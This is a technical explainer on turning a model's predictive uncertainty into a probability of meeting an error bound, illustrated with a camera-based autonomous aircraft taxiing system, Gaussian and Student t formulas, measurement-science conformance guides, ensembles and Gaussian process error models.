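# Quantifying the probability that a model meets an error bound from its predictive uncertainty

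## What does it mean for a model to meet an error bound?

An error bound is a limit on how far a model's estimate may lie from the true value. Such limits are common in engineering. Components on civil aircraft, for example, must meet minimum performance standards. The limits are harder to verify when the component is a machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody can test every input it will receive. Engineers therefore tend to state the probability that the model meets the bound. They can calculate this probability directly if the model supplies a distribution for its error as well as an estimate. The result depends heavily on which event the probability refers to.

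A model here is a rule that takes an input and returns an estimate of some quantity. The error e is the true value of that quantity minus the estimate, for one input. The bound b is the largest error that the requirement allows, and the model meets the bound on that input when |e| ≤ b, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that "model" can also mean the whole set of rules from which the designer chose, such as all linear functions. This report calls that set a "family".

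### An aircraft looking for the centreline

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously, which we use as a running example. A camera on the wing points towards the nose and films the runway. From each image, a deep convolutional neural network (a type of model suited to images, here with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters) estimates the distance from the nose wheel to the runway centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. A conventional controller uses this estimate to steer the aircraft.

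Aviation engineers call this distance the cross-track error. The name is confusing because the network estimates this distance, and "error" here means the error of that estimate. If the nose wheel is 1.2 m to the right of the line and the network returns 0.5 m, the cross-track error is 1.2 m and the error of the estimate is 0.7 m.

Suppose the requirement is that this error stay within 2 m. The figure is only an illustration, since Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for their network. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), does use 2 m, but as a limit on the aircraft's true offset from the centreline. A system can meet one of these limits and break the other. The network may estimate position almost perfectly while the aircraft sits 3 m off the centreline, perhaps because the controller has failed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic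 Assurance* (2024), which uses a similar taxiing system, lists a controller malfunction among the causes of an offset violation, along with centreline markings that the camera cannot see. Conversely, one estimate that is 2.5 m wrong may do no harm if the next image corrects it. Exceeding the offset limit also doesn't necessarily mean leaving the side of the runway, which is the accident everyone wants to avoid. A bound on the estimate's error therefore supports a claim about the aircraft's safety only with an argument connecting the two.

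### Four events behind one phrase

An engineer who says that the network "meets the 2 m bound" could have any of these in mind:

- The single-input event: the error on this image is within 2 m.
- The share event: at least a stated share of the images that the aircraft will meet in operation, say 99%, have errors within 2 m.
- The region event: every image from some set of conditions, say daylight taxiing on this runway, has an error within 2 m.
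- The mission event: no violation occurs between the start of one taxi run and its end.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart their probabilities can be. An image is bad if the network's error on it exceeds 2 m. After testing, an engineer assigns a probability of 0.10 to the network having no bad images, 0.70 to one image in 1,000 being bad, and 0.20 to one in 20 being bad because of a fault that the tests barely touched. A mission consists of 200 images, and for simplicity each is drawn independently from the operating conditions, which also make up the region.

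| Account of the network | Her probability for it | This image within 2 m | At least 99% of images within 2 m | Every image within 2 m | No violation in 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad images | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 bad image in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.819 |
| 1 bad image in 20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | under 0.0001 |
| Weighted average | | 0.989 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

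The same network, bound and evidence give probabilities of 0.989, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.67 for the four events. Using the single-input figure of 0.989 for the region event would overstate that event's probability of 0.10 almost tenfold. The probabilities can also change independently. If the mission grows to 2,000 images, the probability of the mission event drops to about 0.19 and the others stay the same. If the required share rises from 99% to 99.95%, only the probability of the share event changes, dropping to 0.10. The region event is the only one that guarantees all the others when it holds, and it does so only while the aircraft stays inside the region.

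Published work also moves between these events. In their first study, Asaadi and colleagues describe a probability for a single image. In their follow-up, they state the property for a whole taxi run but evaluate it one time step at a time. A high probability of meeting the bound at each individual step is a weaker result than a high probability of meeting it throughout the run.

The probability of the single-input event also depends on what the engineer knows about the input. The 0.989 in the table applies to an image she knows nothing special about. If she can see that the image shows fog, and she suspects that the bad images cluster in fog, then 0.989 is too high for it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a medical test: a patient wants to know how reliable the result is in her own case, and the test's average reliability is a poor substitute. A model that gives a separate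 distribution for each input is meant to provide this more useful figure, but it is harder to tell whether the figure is right, because any one input offers very little to check it against.

### Where the spread comes from

The table worked with three possibilities, but for a continuous quantity such as a distance, the engineer needs a predictive distribution, which is a probability distribution for a value not yet observed, given the data and the model's assumptions. The first Asaadi study fitted a second model to images with known true positions. For a new image, this second model returns a predictive distribution over the network's error. The probability of the single-input event is the part of that distribution between −2 m and 2 m. If the distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), a short formula gives this probability.

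The distribution has width for two reasons. The first is variability in the outcome, called aleatoric or aleatory uncertainty. Images that look alike to the model can still have different errors, and this variation would remain even with a perfect description of the process. A coin toss is the standard example. The second is ignorance of the right model, called epistemic uncertainty. If the training data held only a few foggy images, several different accounts of the typical error in fog fit those data about equally well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the contrast by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can resolve that uncertainty by looking the word up in a dictionary.

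Bayesian statistics combines the two by averaging. Let y be the quantity to predict (here the network's error), x the input, D the data and θ the unknown parameters of the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the standard form:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

For each candidate θ there is a distribution of outcomes, p(y | x, θ), which holds the aleatory scatter. The weight p(θ | D) is how plausible that candidate remains after the data. The integral mixes all the candidates' distributions in proportion to their weights, just as the bottom row of the table mixed three accounts. The variance of the mixture then splits into two terms, the average scatter within the candidates plus the variance of their central predictions:

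Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ])

Suppose every candidate has a scatter of 0.6 m, and the candidates' central predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 m. The variances add to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 m², so the predictive standard deviation is 1.0 m.

Predicting from the single best value of θ, as if it were the truth, drops the second term. The standard deviation shrinks to 0.6 m, and the 2 m bound, measured from the centre of the distribution, appears to lie more than three standard deviations out instead of two. The table shows the same effect. The account the engineer thinks most likely has one bad image in 1,000, so using it alone gives a violation probability of 0.001. Averaging over all three accounts gives 0.0107, more than ten times as much, and nearly all of that comes from an account she thought had only a one in five chance of being right. With plenty of data,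 the weights concentrate on one candidate and using it alone introduces little error, provided that the family contains a good description of the truth.

That proviso matters because the integral averages only over candidates inside the chosen family, so the predictive distribution does not widen to account for the possibility that they are all wrong. Haußmann and colleagues count a badly chosen family, and a move to conditions unlike the training data, as kinds of epistemic uncertainty, but the second term of the variance may not reflect either. Rudner and Toner (2024) write in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that even if a model's stated uncertainties match reality in the laboratory, they are not guaranteed to match on data that differ in some meaningful way.

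The two kinds of uncertainty are also less distinct than in the coin and dictionary examples. A die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion, and a second measurement can make apparent noise predictable. Haußmann and colleagues note that radioactive decay is different, because in standard quantum mechanics no extra detail would make it predictable. The trained camera network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same estimate. Which of its errors count as random depends on how much of the image and its surroundings the second model takes into account.

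Recent work disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard measure labels all the uncertainty epistemic, although no amount of training data reduces it. Young proposes separating the uncertainty that further samples can reduce from the uncertainty that depends on the mechanism generating them. In the runway example, thousands more images taken at noon in clear weather would presumably do little to reduce uncertainty in fog. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argued more broadly that researchers want the scheme to express more concepts than its two categories can represent, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes up this criticism. These objections don't change the probability of meeting the bound, which depends on the whole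 predictive distribution however one labels its parts. The labels matter when the engineer decides whether to collect more images, fit a better camera or have the aircraft stop when the spread grows.

### Two readings of "probability"

On one reading, a probability is a long-run frequency. A violation probability of 0.001 then means that, over an endless run of images of some kind, the network would violate its bound on one in 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces this view through John Venn and Richard von Mises and sets out its best-known difficulties. A single case has no frequency, and von Mises accepted that the probability of one particular person's death is therefore a phrase without meaning. The frequency also depends on the class of images chosen. The same image can belong to the class of all taxiing images, all foggy ones,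 or all foggy ones from one runway at dusk, and the share of violations may differ in each. The advantage of this reading is that anyone can compare the probability with evidence by counting violations.

On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief. Augustus De Morgan stated this view in 1847, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti later used bets to measure degrees of belief. To believe to degree 0.99 that the error on this image is within 2 m is to regard 0.99 as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if it is and nothing if it isn't. This reading applies to single cases without difficulty. Beliefs must still obey the rules of probability, because someone whose beliefs break them would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But this is only a demand for consistency, and a fairly weak one, since an engineer whose network misses this bound on half of all images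 can hold 0.99 without contradicting herself. The number deserves trust only if something besides consistency ties it to the network's actual errors.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), following the philosopher Ian Hacking, associates aleatoric probability with stable frequencies and epistemic probability with belief. In the invented table, the bad-image rates in the rows are frequencies, and the weights 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 are beliefs. The distinction matters most for the share event and the region event, because each is either true or false of a given network in given conditions. A probability of 0.80 for the share event can only be a belief, unless one imagines repeating the whole test with fresh data, which is the idea behind confidence levels.

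### Why a safety case wants a number

These probabilities usually go into a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines one as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough factory in 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The environment matters because a different one means different images, which could change every column of the table.

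An argument of this kind can be made entirely in words, and many of its steps have to be, but a number helps when somebody must make a decision. Rudner and Toner give the example of a doctor who would order different tests for a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease and one with a 30% chance, although neither is likely to be ill. In the 2020 study by Asaadi and colleagues, the decision is made by the aircraft's software during taxiing. The software cannot use a written argument, but it can compare a probability with a threshold and then continue, slow down or stop. The study treated the claim of safe taxiing as failed once the probability that the true offset was 2 m or more reached 0.3. That threshold was based on the engineering judgement of the team's industrial partners, as a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often. It triggers action at one moment of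 one taxi run, so it is different from a limit on how often violations may occur over the aircraft's working life, which would be a probability of a different event.

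## How does a Gaussian predictive distribution give the probability?

Suppose the second model in the taxiing example returns a Gaussian distribution for the network's error on a new image, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To find how much of this distribution lies inside the bound, one expresses the distance to each limit in standard deviations. The standardised error (e − μ)/σ has a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is at most z, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The error lies between −b and b exactly when the standardised error lies between (−b − μ)/σ and (b − μ)/σ, so

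P(|e| ≤ b) = Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((−b − μ)/σ)

The mean μ is the bias, the amount by which the network is wrong on average for images like this one. If μ = 0.3 m, σ = 0.6 m and b = 2 m, the upper limit is (2 − 0.3)/0.6 = 2.83 standard deviations above the mean, and the lower limit is 3.83 below it. The probability of meeting the bound is about 99.76%, so the probability of violating it is about 0.24%. Nearly all of that 0.24% lies beyond the upper limit, because the bias shifts the distribution towards it.

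If the engineer knows about the bias, she can add 0.3 m to every estimate. The error distribution is then centred on zero and the formula simplifies to

P(|e| ≤ b) = 2Φ(b/σ) − 1

Both limits are now 3.33 standard deviations away, and the violation probability drops to 0.09%. This assumes that she knows the bias exactly. If her estimate of 0.3 m has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, that uncertainty remains after the correction. The variances add to 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 m², so σ becomes 0.63 m and the violation probability is 0.16%.

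Sometimes only errors in one direction are dangerous. If there is a ditch to the right of the runway and open grass to the left, the engineer may care only about images where the aircraft is much further right than the network estimates. The probability that the error stays within a one-sided bound b is P(e ≤ b) = Φ((b − μ)/σ). If the error distribution is centred on zero, the probability of violating this bound is half the probability of violating the two-sided bound.

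### How small must the spread be?

A designer often starts with a violation probability that the requirement allows and asks how precise the model has to be. For a centred Gaussian, each allowed probability corresponds to a fixed ratio of b to σ.

| Allowed violation probability | Smallest b/σ, two-sided | Largest σ for b = 2 m, two-sided | Smallest b/σ, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.96 | 1.02 m | 1.64 |
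| 1% | 2.58 | 0.78 m | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.29 | 0.61 m | 3.09 |
| 0.01% | 3.89 | 0.51 m | 3.72 |
| 0.0001% | 4.89 | 0.41 m | 4.75 |

A two-sided violation probability of 10⁻⁴ therefore requires σ ≤ b/3.89. Bias lowers the largest allowable σ. With μ = 0.3 m, nearly all of the violation probability comes from the nearer limit, which is 1.7 m from the mean, so the one-sided ratio applies and σ can be at most 1.7/3.72 = 0.46 m.

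In the table, lowering the violation probability from 1% to 0.01% requires reducing σ by only a third. But smaller probabilities are proportionally more sensitive to errors in σ. If the true spread is 10% larger than the stated σ, a nominal violation probability of 5% is really 7.5%, while a nominal 0.01% is really 0.04%. These figures also assume that errors stay Gaussian far from the centre, where real errors are often more frequent than a Gaussian distribution implies.

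### The same formula in measurement science

Laboratories face the same problem when they check a product against its specification, since every measurement has some uncertainty. The international guide on this subject is JCGM 106:2012, written by a joint committee of international bodies concerned with measurement. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces it in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted the same text as Guide 98-4, *Role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment*.

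The guide calls the probability that an item meets its specification the "conformance probability". For a Gaussian distribution with best estimate y and standard uncertainty u, and for lower and upper limits T_L and T_U, it is

p_c = Φ((T_U − y)/u) − Φ((T_L − y)/u)

Replacing y with μ, u with σ and the two limits with −b and b turns this into the formula above. In one of the guide's examples, the viscosity of a motor oil sample has to be between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. The laboratory measures 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8. The reading is within the limits, but the probability that the oil conforms is only 66%.

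Some of the guide's specifications are error bounds in this report's sense. For example, a 1 kg reference weight of the highest class may differ from 1 kg by at most 500 µg in either direction. For symmetric limits like these, the guide defines a "measurement capability index" equal to b/(2σ). When the index is 1, σ is half the bound, and the conformance probability reaches 95% only if the best estimate lies in roughly the central tenth of the permitted range. In the taxiing example, that would mean σ = 1 m and a bias of at most about 0.2 m. Legal metrology has used a stricter rule for verifying instruments, requiring an index of at least 3, so that σ is at most a sixth of the bound. Even under this rule, an instrument passes if its estimated error is exactly on the limit, although the probability that it violates the limit is then about 50%. Some standards therefore place the acceptance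 limit inside the specification limits.

The guide's general rule is to integrate the probability density over all permitted values, and the Gaussian formula is a special case of it. Asaadi and colleagues did this integration numerically in 2020 for the aircraft's true offset from the centreline. They divided the runway's width into cells, added the probabilities of the cells between −2 m and 2 m, and obtained about 95% for one moment of a test run.

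JCGM (2008), in an earlier guide on uncertainty calculations, recommends assuming a Gaussian when only a best estimate of a quantity and its standard uncertainty are known. This follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to what is already known. The Gaussian is a sensible default but not a cautious one, because other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation put more probability beyond a distant limit.

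The laboratory analogy is also imperfect, because the metrologist has measured the item she is judging, while the engineer has no such measurement of the network's error on a new image during taxiing. Measuring that error would require knowing the true position, which would make the network unnecessary. The engineer's μ and σ come from errors on other images, so their accuracy depends on how closely those images resemble the new one.

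JCGM 106 covers individual items, and its probability corresponds to the single-input event. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) applies the same scheme to finite lots of products and to manufacturing processes, which is closer to the share event.

### Which variance belongs in the formula

The second model in the taxiing example is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, derives the predictive distribution. The model treats each observation as the value of an underlying function f plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σₙ². At a new input x*, the variance of the underlying function is

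V[f*] = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k*

Here k is the covariance function, which describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. K contains the values of k for all pairs of training inputs, k* contains those between the new input and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Predicting a new noisy observation adds the noise variance σₙ², giving a total variance of V[f*] + σₙ².

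These two variances can be very different. Suppose the prior standard deviation of f is 1 m, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 m, and the training data contain 100 images that the model regards as identical to the new one. The formula gives V[f*] = 0.36/100.36, a standard deviation of 0.06 m. If we use this as σ, a 2 m bound is 33 standard deviations away and a violation looks impossible. If we include the noise, σ is 0.603 m and the violation probability is 0.09%. More data would shrink the standard deviation of f* towards zero but barely change the one that includes noise, because the first is epistemic and the second is mostly aleatory.

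The right variance depends on what the "noise" consists of. In the taxiing example, the network's error may really differ between images that look alike to the second model. That variation is part of the error, so the engineer must include it. But some of the noise may come from the instrument that recorded the "true" positions, whose inaccuracy makes the observed errors scatter even if the network's real errors don't. The bound applies to the real error, so the engineer should leave this part out. If the whole 0.6 m came from the instrument, the right spread would be 0.06 m, and adding the noise would be far too pessimistic.

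Usually both are present, and an independent calibration of the instrument can separate them where the errors alone can't. If the calibration shows that the reference positions have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the variance of the network's own scatter is 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 m². Adding V[f*] gives a σ of 0.57 m and a violation probability of about 0.04%.

This confusion is easy to fall into. The algorithm printed in *Regression* returns the variance of the underlying function, and anyone who misses the remark about adding the noise variance for noisy data gets the smaller number. The noise level is also an estimate, and it depends on the other settings. The chapter shows this with data whose noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the assumed length-scale (roughly, how far the input must move before the function changes much) was too short, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, because the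 function could bend to pass through nearly every point. When the length-scale was too long, the fitted noise rose to 0.89. The standard criterion for comparing such fits clearly favored the correct settings in this case, but the fits differed in how much of the same scatter they attributed to noise rather than to the function.

### When the spread is itself an estimate

So far σ has been known. Suppose instead that the engineer has only n independent Gaussian test errors for images of some kind, with an average of zero and a sample standard deviation of s. The simplest approach, called the plug-in method, is to substitute s for σ in the formula. With s = 0.5 m and a tighter bound of b = 1.5 m, the bound is three standard deviations from zero, so the plug-in violation probability is 0.27%.

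The plug-in figure is too low because an average of zero in a small sample does not show that the true mean is zero. The sample average has its own variance, so the difference between a new error and that average has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Duke University's course notes *Prediction* show the effect when σ is known and only the mean is estimated. With five observations, a plug-in interval meant to contain the next observation 95% of the time contains it 93% of the time.

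The other reason is that s may be too small. With ten errors and s = 0.5 m, a conventional 95% interval for the true σ runs from about 0.34 m to 0.91 m. About 10% of errors exceed 1.5 m if σ is near the upper end, and almost none do if it is near the lower end. These possibilities don't average out to 0.27%, because the violation probability can rise much further above that value than it can fall below it.

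Both effects are taken into account in Student's t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its "degrees of freedom" control how heavy the tails are, and the curve approaches a Gaussian as they increase. When the sample average is zero, the next error follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of s√(1 + 1/n), so

P(|e| ≤ b) = 2F(b / (s√(1 + 1/n))) − 1

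where F is the t distribution's counterpart of Φ. For n = 10 the scale is 0.524 m, the bound lies 2.86 scale units out, and the violation probability is about 1.9%, seven times the plug-in figure. Widening the scale while keeping a Gaussian shape would give only 0.42%, so most of the increase comes from not knowing σ.

| Number of test errors (s = 0.5 m, b = 1.5 m) | Violation probability |
|---|---|
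| 5 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 0.62% |
| 100 | 0.36% |
| σ known to be 0.5 m, mean known to be zero | 0.27% |

The Duke notes derive this kind of interval both with the classical method and by Bayesian averaging over the unknown mean and variance. The two derivations give the same numbers when the prior is almost uninformative, although the probabilities mean different things.

In an example from OIML's guide, a laboratory screens animals for the banned steroid nandrolone, which also occurs naturally in some of them. It wants to be 95% sure that the level exceeds a threshold before it flags a sample. Because the laboratory estimated the standard deviation of its measurements from ten test samples, the guide uses the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which gives a margin of 1.83 standard deviations. A Gaussian would give 1.64.

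JCGM gives a t distribution with the same degrees of freedom and a scale of s/√n, but it describes the unknown mean of the readings, which is what a laboratory wants when it measures the same object repeatedly. Using it for the next error by mistake would reduce the violation probability in the ten-error example from 1.9% to about 6 in a million. Like the earlier mistake with Gaussian processes, this uses the uncertainty of an average in place of the uncertainty of an individual case.

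### Ensembles

The t distribution is an average of many Gaussians with different spreads, weighted by how plausible each spread is. An ensemble produces a similar average from a handful of models. The designer trains several models separately, for instance from different random starting points, and each one returns its own Gaussian for the same input. If member m gives mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ for the error, and all M members have equal weight, the probability of meeting the bound is the average of the members' probabilities:

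P(|e| ≤ b) = (1/M) Σₘ [Φ((b − μₘ)/σₘ) − Φ((−b − μₘ)/σₘ)]

Each mean must describe the error of the estimate that the aircraft uses. If the controller steers by the ensemble's average estimate, μₘ is member m's predicted position minus that average, which is generally not zero.

A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the whole mixture can have tails that are too heavy or too light, so applying the ordinary formula to it can give the wrong probability.

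Suppose five members each predict a Gaussian error with mean zero, four with a standard deviation of 0.4 m and one with 1.0 m. For a 2 m bound, the first four each give a violation probability of less than one in a million, and the fifth gives 4.6%. The average is 0.91%. The mixture's variance is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.328 m², so the fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.57 m and a violation probability of 0.048%. The fit understates the risk by a factor of 19 because it averages the fifth member's large variance with the small variances of the other four.

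Now suppose four members all predict a standard deviation of 0.5 m, but two predict a mean error of −1 m and two predict +1 m. Each member gives a violation probability of 2.3%, and so does the mixture. The fitted Gaussian has a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 m² and gives 7.4%, about three times the mixture's value. The mixture has two peaks inside the bound and little probability beyond them, whereas a Gaussian has to extend further out to have the same variance.

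Averaging the members' probabilities takes no more effort than fitting the Gaussian, and it is exact for the mixture.

### Errors in two dimensions

Many estimates are positions on a map, and the requirement is then a circle: the true position must lie within b of the estimated one. Suppose the errors in the two directions are independent and centred, with the same standard deviation σ. The probability density depends only on the distance r from the centre, so one can add it up over thin rings. A ring of radius r and width dr has area 2πr dr, and it contains probability (r/σ²) exp(−r²/(2σ²)) dr. Summing from zero to b gives

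P(r ≤ b) = 1 − exp(−b²/(2σ²))

With σ = 0.6 m and b = 2 m, the violation probability is 0.39%, more than four times the 0.09% in one dimension. Multiplying the two one-dimensional probabilities of staying within 2 m gives the probability of landing in a square with 4 m sides, which implies a violation probability of 0.17%. This is too low because the square includes corners outside the circle, where both errors are within 2 m but the total distance is more. To keep the violation probability at or below p, σ must be at most b/√(−2 ln p). For p = 10⁻⁴, this limit is b/4.29, compared with b/3.89 in one dimension.

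Errors are often larger in one direction than in the other, or are correlated. The joint Gaussian then has elliptical contours, described by a covariance matrix that holds the two variances and the covariance between them. Rotating the axes to line up with the ellipse removes the correlation. But if the standard deviations along the rotated axes differ, the probability inside a circle has no formula as simple as the one above, and it requires numerical integration. The probability depends on the shape of the ellipse as well as the total variance. For example, standard deviations of 0.8 m and 0.28 m have almost the same total variance as 0.6 m in both directions, but the violation probability for a 2 m circle rises from 0.39% to about 1.3%, because the long axis of the ellipse extends much closer to the limit.

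Simulation works for any of these distributions. The engineer draws many random errors and calculates the fraction that fall inside the bound. For an ensemble, she picks a member at random for each draw and then samples from its Gaussian. Rare violations need many draws. At a violation probability of 10⁻⁴, a million draws contain about 100 violations, and the estimate is still uncertain by about 10%. When each run of a model is too slow for this, JCGM's guide suggests making 50 or 100 runs and fitting a Gaussian to the results, while acknowledging that this is less reliable. That may be good enough for a 95% interval, but at a violation probability of 10⁻⁴, a hundred runs would probably contain no violations, and the answer would come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the tail.

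## How has the calculation been applied to learned components?

The Gaussian formula needs a mean and a standard deviation for every new image. In their first taxiing study, Asaadi and colleagues obtained both from their Gaussian process, which predicts the camera network's error on a new image from its known errors on similar images.

### Building the error model

An image with 360 × 200 pixels and three colour channels contains 216,000 numbers, and Gaussian processes work poorly with that many. To define similarity between images, the team therefore replaced each image with the values that the network computes from it in a late layer, just after the convolutional part. They shortened this list with principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations that keep most of the variation. They then clustered the shortened images and sampled training examples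 from the clusters, so that a small training set could represent many kinds of image.

The covariance between the errors on two images then depends on the distance d between their shortened versions. The study used the squared exponential function,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where s is the standard deviation of the error before any data and ℓ is the length-scale. Let X be the training images, E the network's errors on them, and X′ the new images. If the expected error is zero before any data, the predicted errors on the new images are jointly Gaussian with

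mean = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′, X′) − K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, X′)

Here K(X′, X) holds the value of k for every pair of a new image and a training image, and the other K's are defined the same way.

Suppose there is one training image and one new image, s is 1 m, and the network's error on the training image was 0.8 m. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the new image's error has a predicted mean of 0.8ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². The last column below shows the result of putting these into the formula for a 2 m bound.

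| Distance between the images | ρ | Predicted mean | Predicted σ | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46ℓ | 0.9 | 0.72 m | 0.44 m | 0.17% |
| 1.55ℓ | 0.3 | 0.24 m | 0.95 m | 4.2% |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 1.00 m | 4.6% |

The top and bottom rows of the table may both be unreliable. In the top row the uncertainty is zero, which Asaadi and colleagues accept for the training images, where they have already seen the network's error. But a different image with the same shortened version would also get a σ of zero, and its error could be quite different. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that the network may compute similar features from very different images, and that the principal components may leave out a feature with a large effect on the error. A noise term like the one in the previous section would allow for this, but their equations don't include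 one.

In the bottom row, the training data have no effect, so the 4.6% comes entirely from the choice of s. It would be 4.6% even if the network were wrong by 10 m on every image of that kind. A large σ therefore indicates that the Gaussian process has no relevant data, but it doesn't measure the network's error on those images.

Asaadi and colleagues described the last step in the table, converting the predicted Gaussian to a probability, but did not carry it out because they had no accuracy requirement. Their results therefore concern only the predicted distributions. They call the probability "confidence", a term that has a different meaning in frequentist statistics.

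### What the simulator runs showed

All the images came from a commercial flight simulator and showed an airport where parts of some centrelines are obscured. The team trained the camera network on images from noon in clear weather. They then ran it on 5,600 images from noon in clear and overcast weather, and used 600 of these to train the Gaussian process. They kept other images from the same two conditions for testing, and added images from noon in fog and 6 pm in clear weather.

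In the familiar conditions, 68% of the network's errors fell within one predicted σ of the predicted mean and 91% fell within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a Gaussian. The team considered this reasonably accurate, and it is as a general description of the errors. An error bound, however, depends on how often large errors occur. About 9% of errors lay beyond two σ, compared with 4.6% for a Gaussian, so a bound two σ from the predicted mean would have failed about twice as often as the formula implies. A single correction factor would not fix this. Widening every σ by 18% would match the observed 91%, but the model would then predict that only 60% of errors lie within one original σ, when 68% did.

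The misses were also clustered. On one run in clear noon conditions, σ was large for roughly the first 350 images, and some of the actual errors fell outside even the two-σ band. The predictions were then accurate until about image 1,200. Both models had trained on clear noon images, but that did not guarantee that the training set covered the start of this run. The team hypothesized that they had drawn too few samples from that part.

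The predicted σ's were noticeably larger overall in fog and in evening light. Asaadi and colleagues concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in those conditions. They suggested recording how σ is distributed in familiar conditions and flagging any image whose σ is abnormally high by comparison.

This alarm responds to unfamiliar images, but a network can handle some unfamiliar images well and fail on familiar ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates inputs that differ from the training data from inputs on which the model fails. Failures on familiar images are the dangerous ones for this method, because a familiar image gets a small σ and hence a high probability of meeting the bound.

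### A small error and a large offset

Suppose all of this works, and the network's error on the current image has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a σ of 0.6 m. The probability that the error is within 2 m is then 99.9%. The probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline also depends on the network's estimate, because the true offset is the estimate plus the error. The two probabilities are equal if the estimate is zero, but the second falls to 69% if the estimate is 1.7 m and to 20% if it is 2.5 m.

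The controller adds a further complication because it turns estimation errors into movement. *SAVER*, a toolbox paper discussed below, sets the steering angle for this taxiing problem to −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the estimated distance from the centreline in metres and θ is the estimated heading relative to it in degrees. If the position estimate is always 1.5 m too far to the left and the heading estimate is perfect, the aircraft settles where the *estimated* offset is zero and taxis 1.5 m to the right of the line. Every image meets a 2 m error bound, but the aircraft has used three quarters of the permitted offset. Errors that jump from side to side would do less harm, since the steering corrections would largely cancel.

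If the position estimate is perfect but the heading estimate is wrong by 2°, the aircraft settles about 1.2 m off the centreline, because the steering is zero when 0.74p equals 0.44 × 2 in magnitude. Even a very high probability that the position error is within its bound would not reveal this offset.

Errors may also depend on where the aircraft is. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searched for starting positions from which a simulated aircraft leaves the safe area. The camera network caused extra failures mainly near the edges of the runway, and in one case it treated another runway marking as the centreline. An average over a whole taxi run, most of it spent near the middle, would hide an error that grows as the aircraft nears the edge. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) states formally that a controller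 proven safe with perfect perception loses that guarantee once a neural network supplies the measurements.

### A probability for the aircraft's position

Asaadi and colleagues (2020) therefore modelled the whole control loop with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of random variables repeated at each time step with links showing which depend on which. The true offset at each step depends on the previous true offset, because the aircraft has inertia, and on earlier estimates of position and heading, because the controller used them to steer. The current image also provides evidence about the offset, unless a detector flags the image as unlike the training data.

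The team first used their Gaussian process to model the link between image and offset. Adding its error distribution to the network's estimate gives a distribution for the true position, as in the 1.7 m example. This required a lot of computation with images, so they switched to 280 decision trees that assign probabilities to nine cells across the runway, seven of them within 2 m of the centreline. The probabilities for those seven cells add up to about 95%, the figure given in the previous section.

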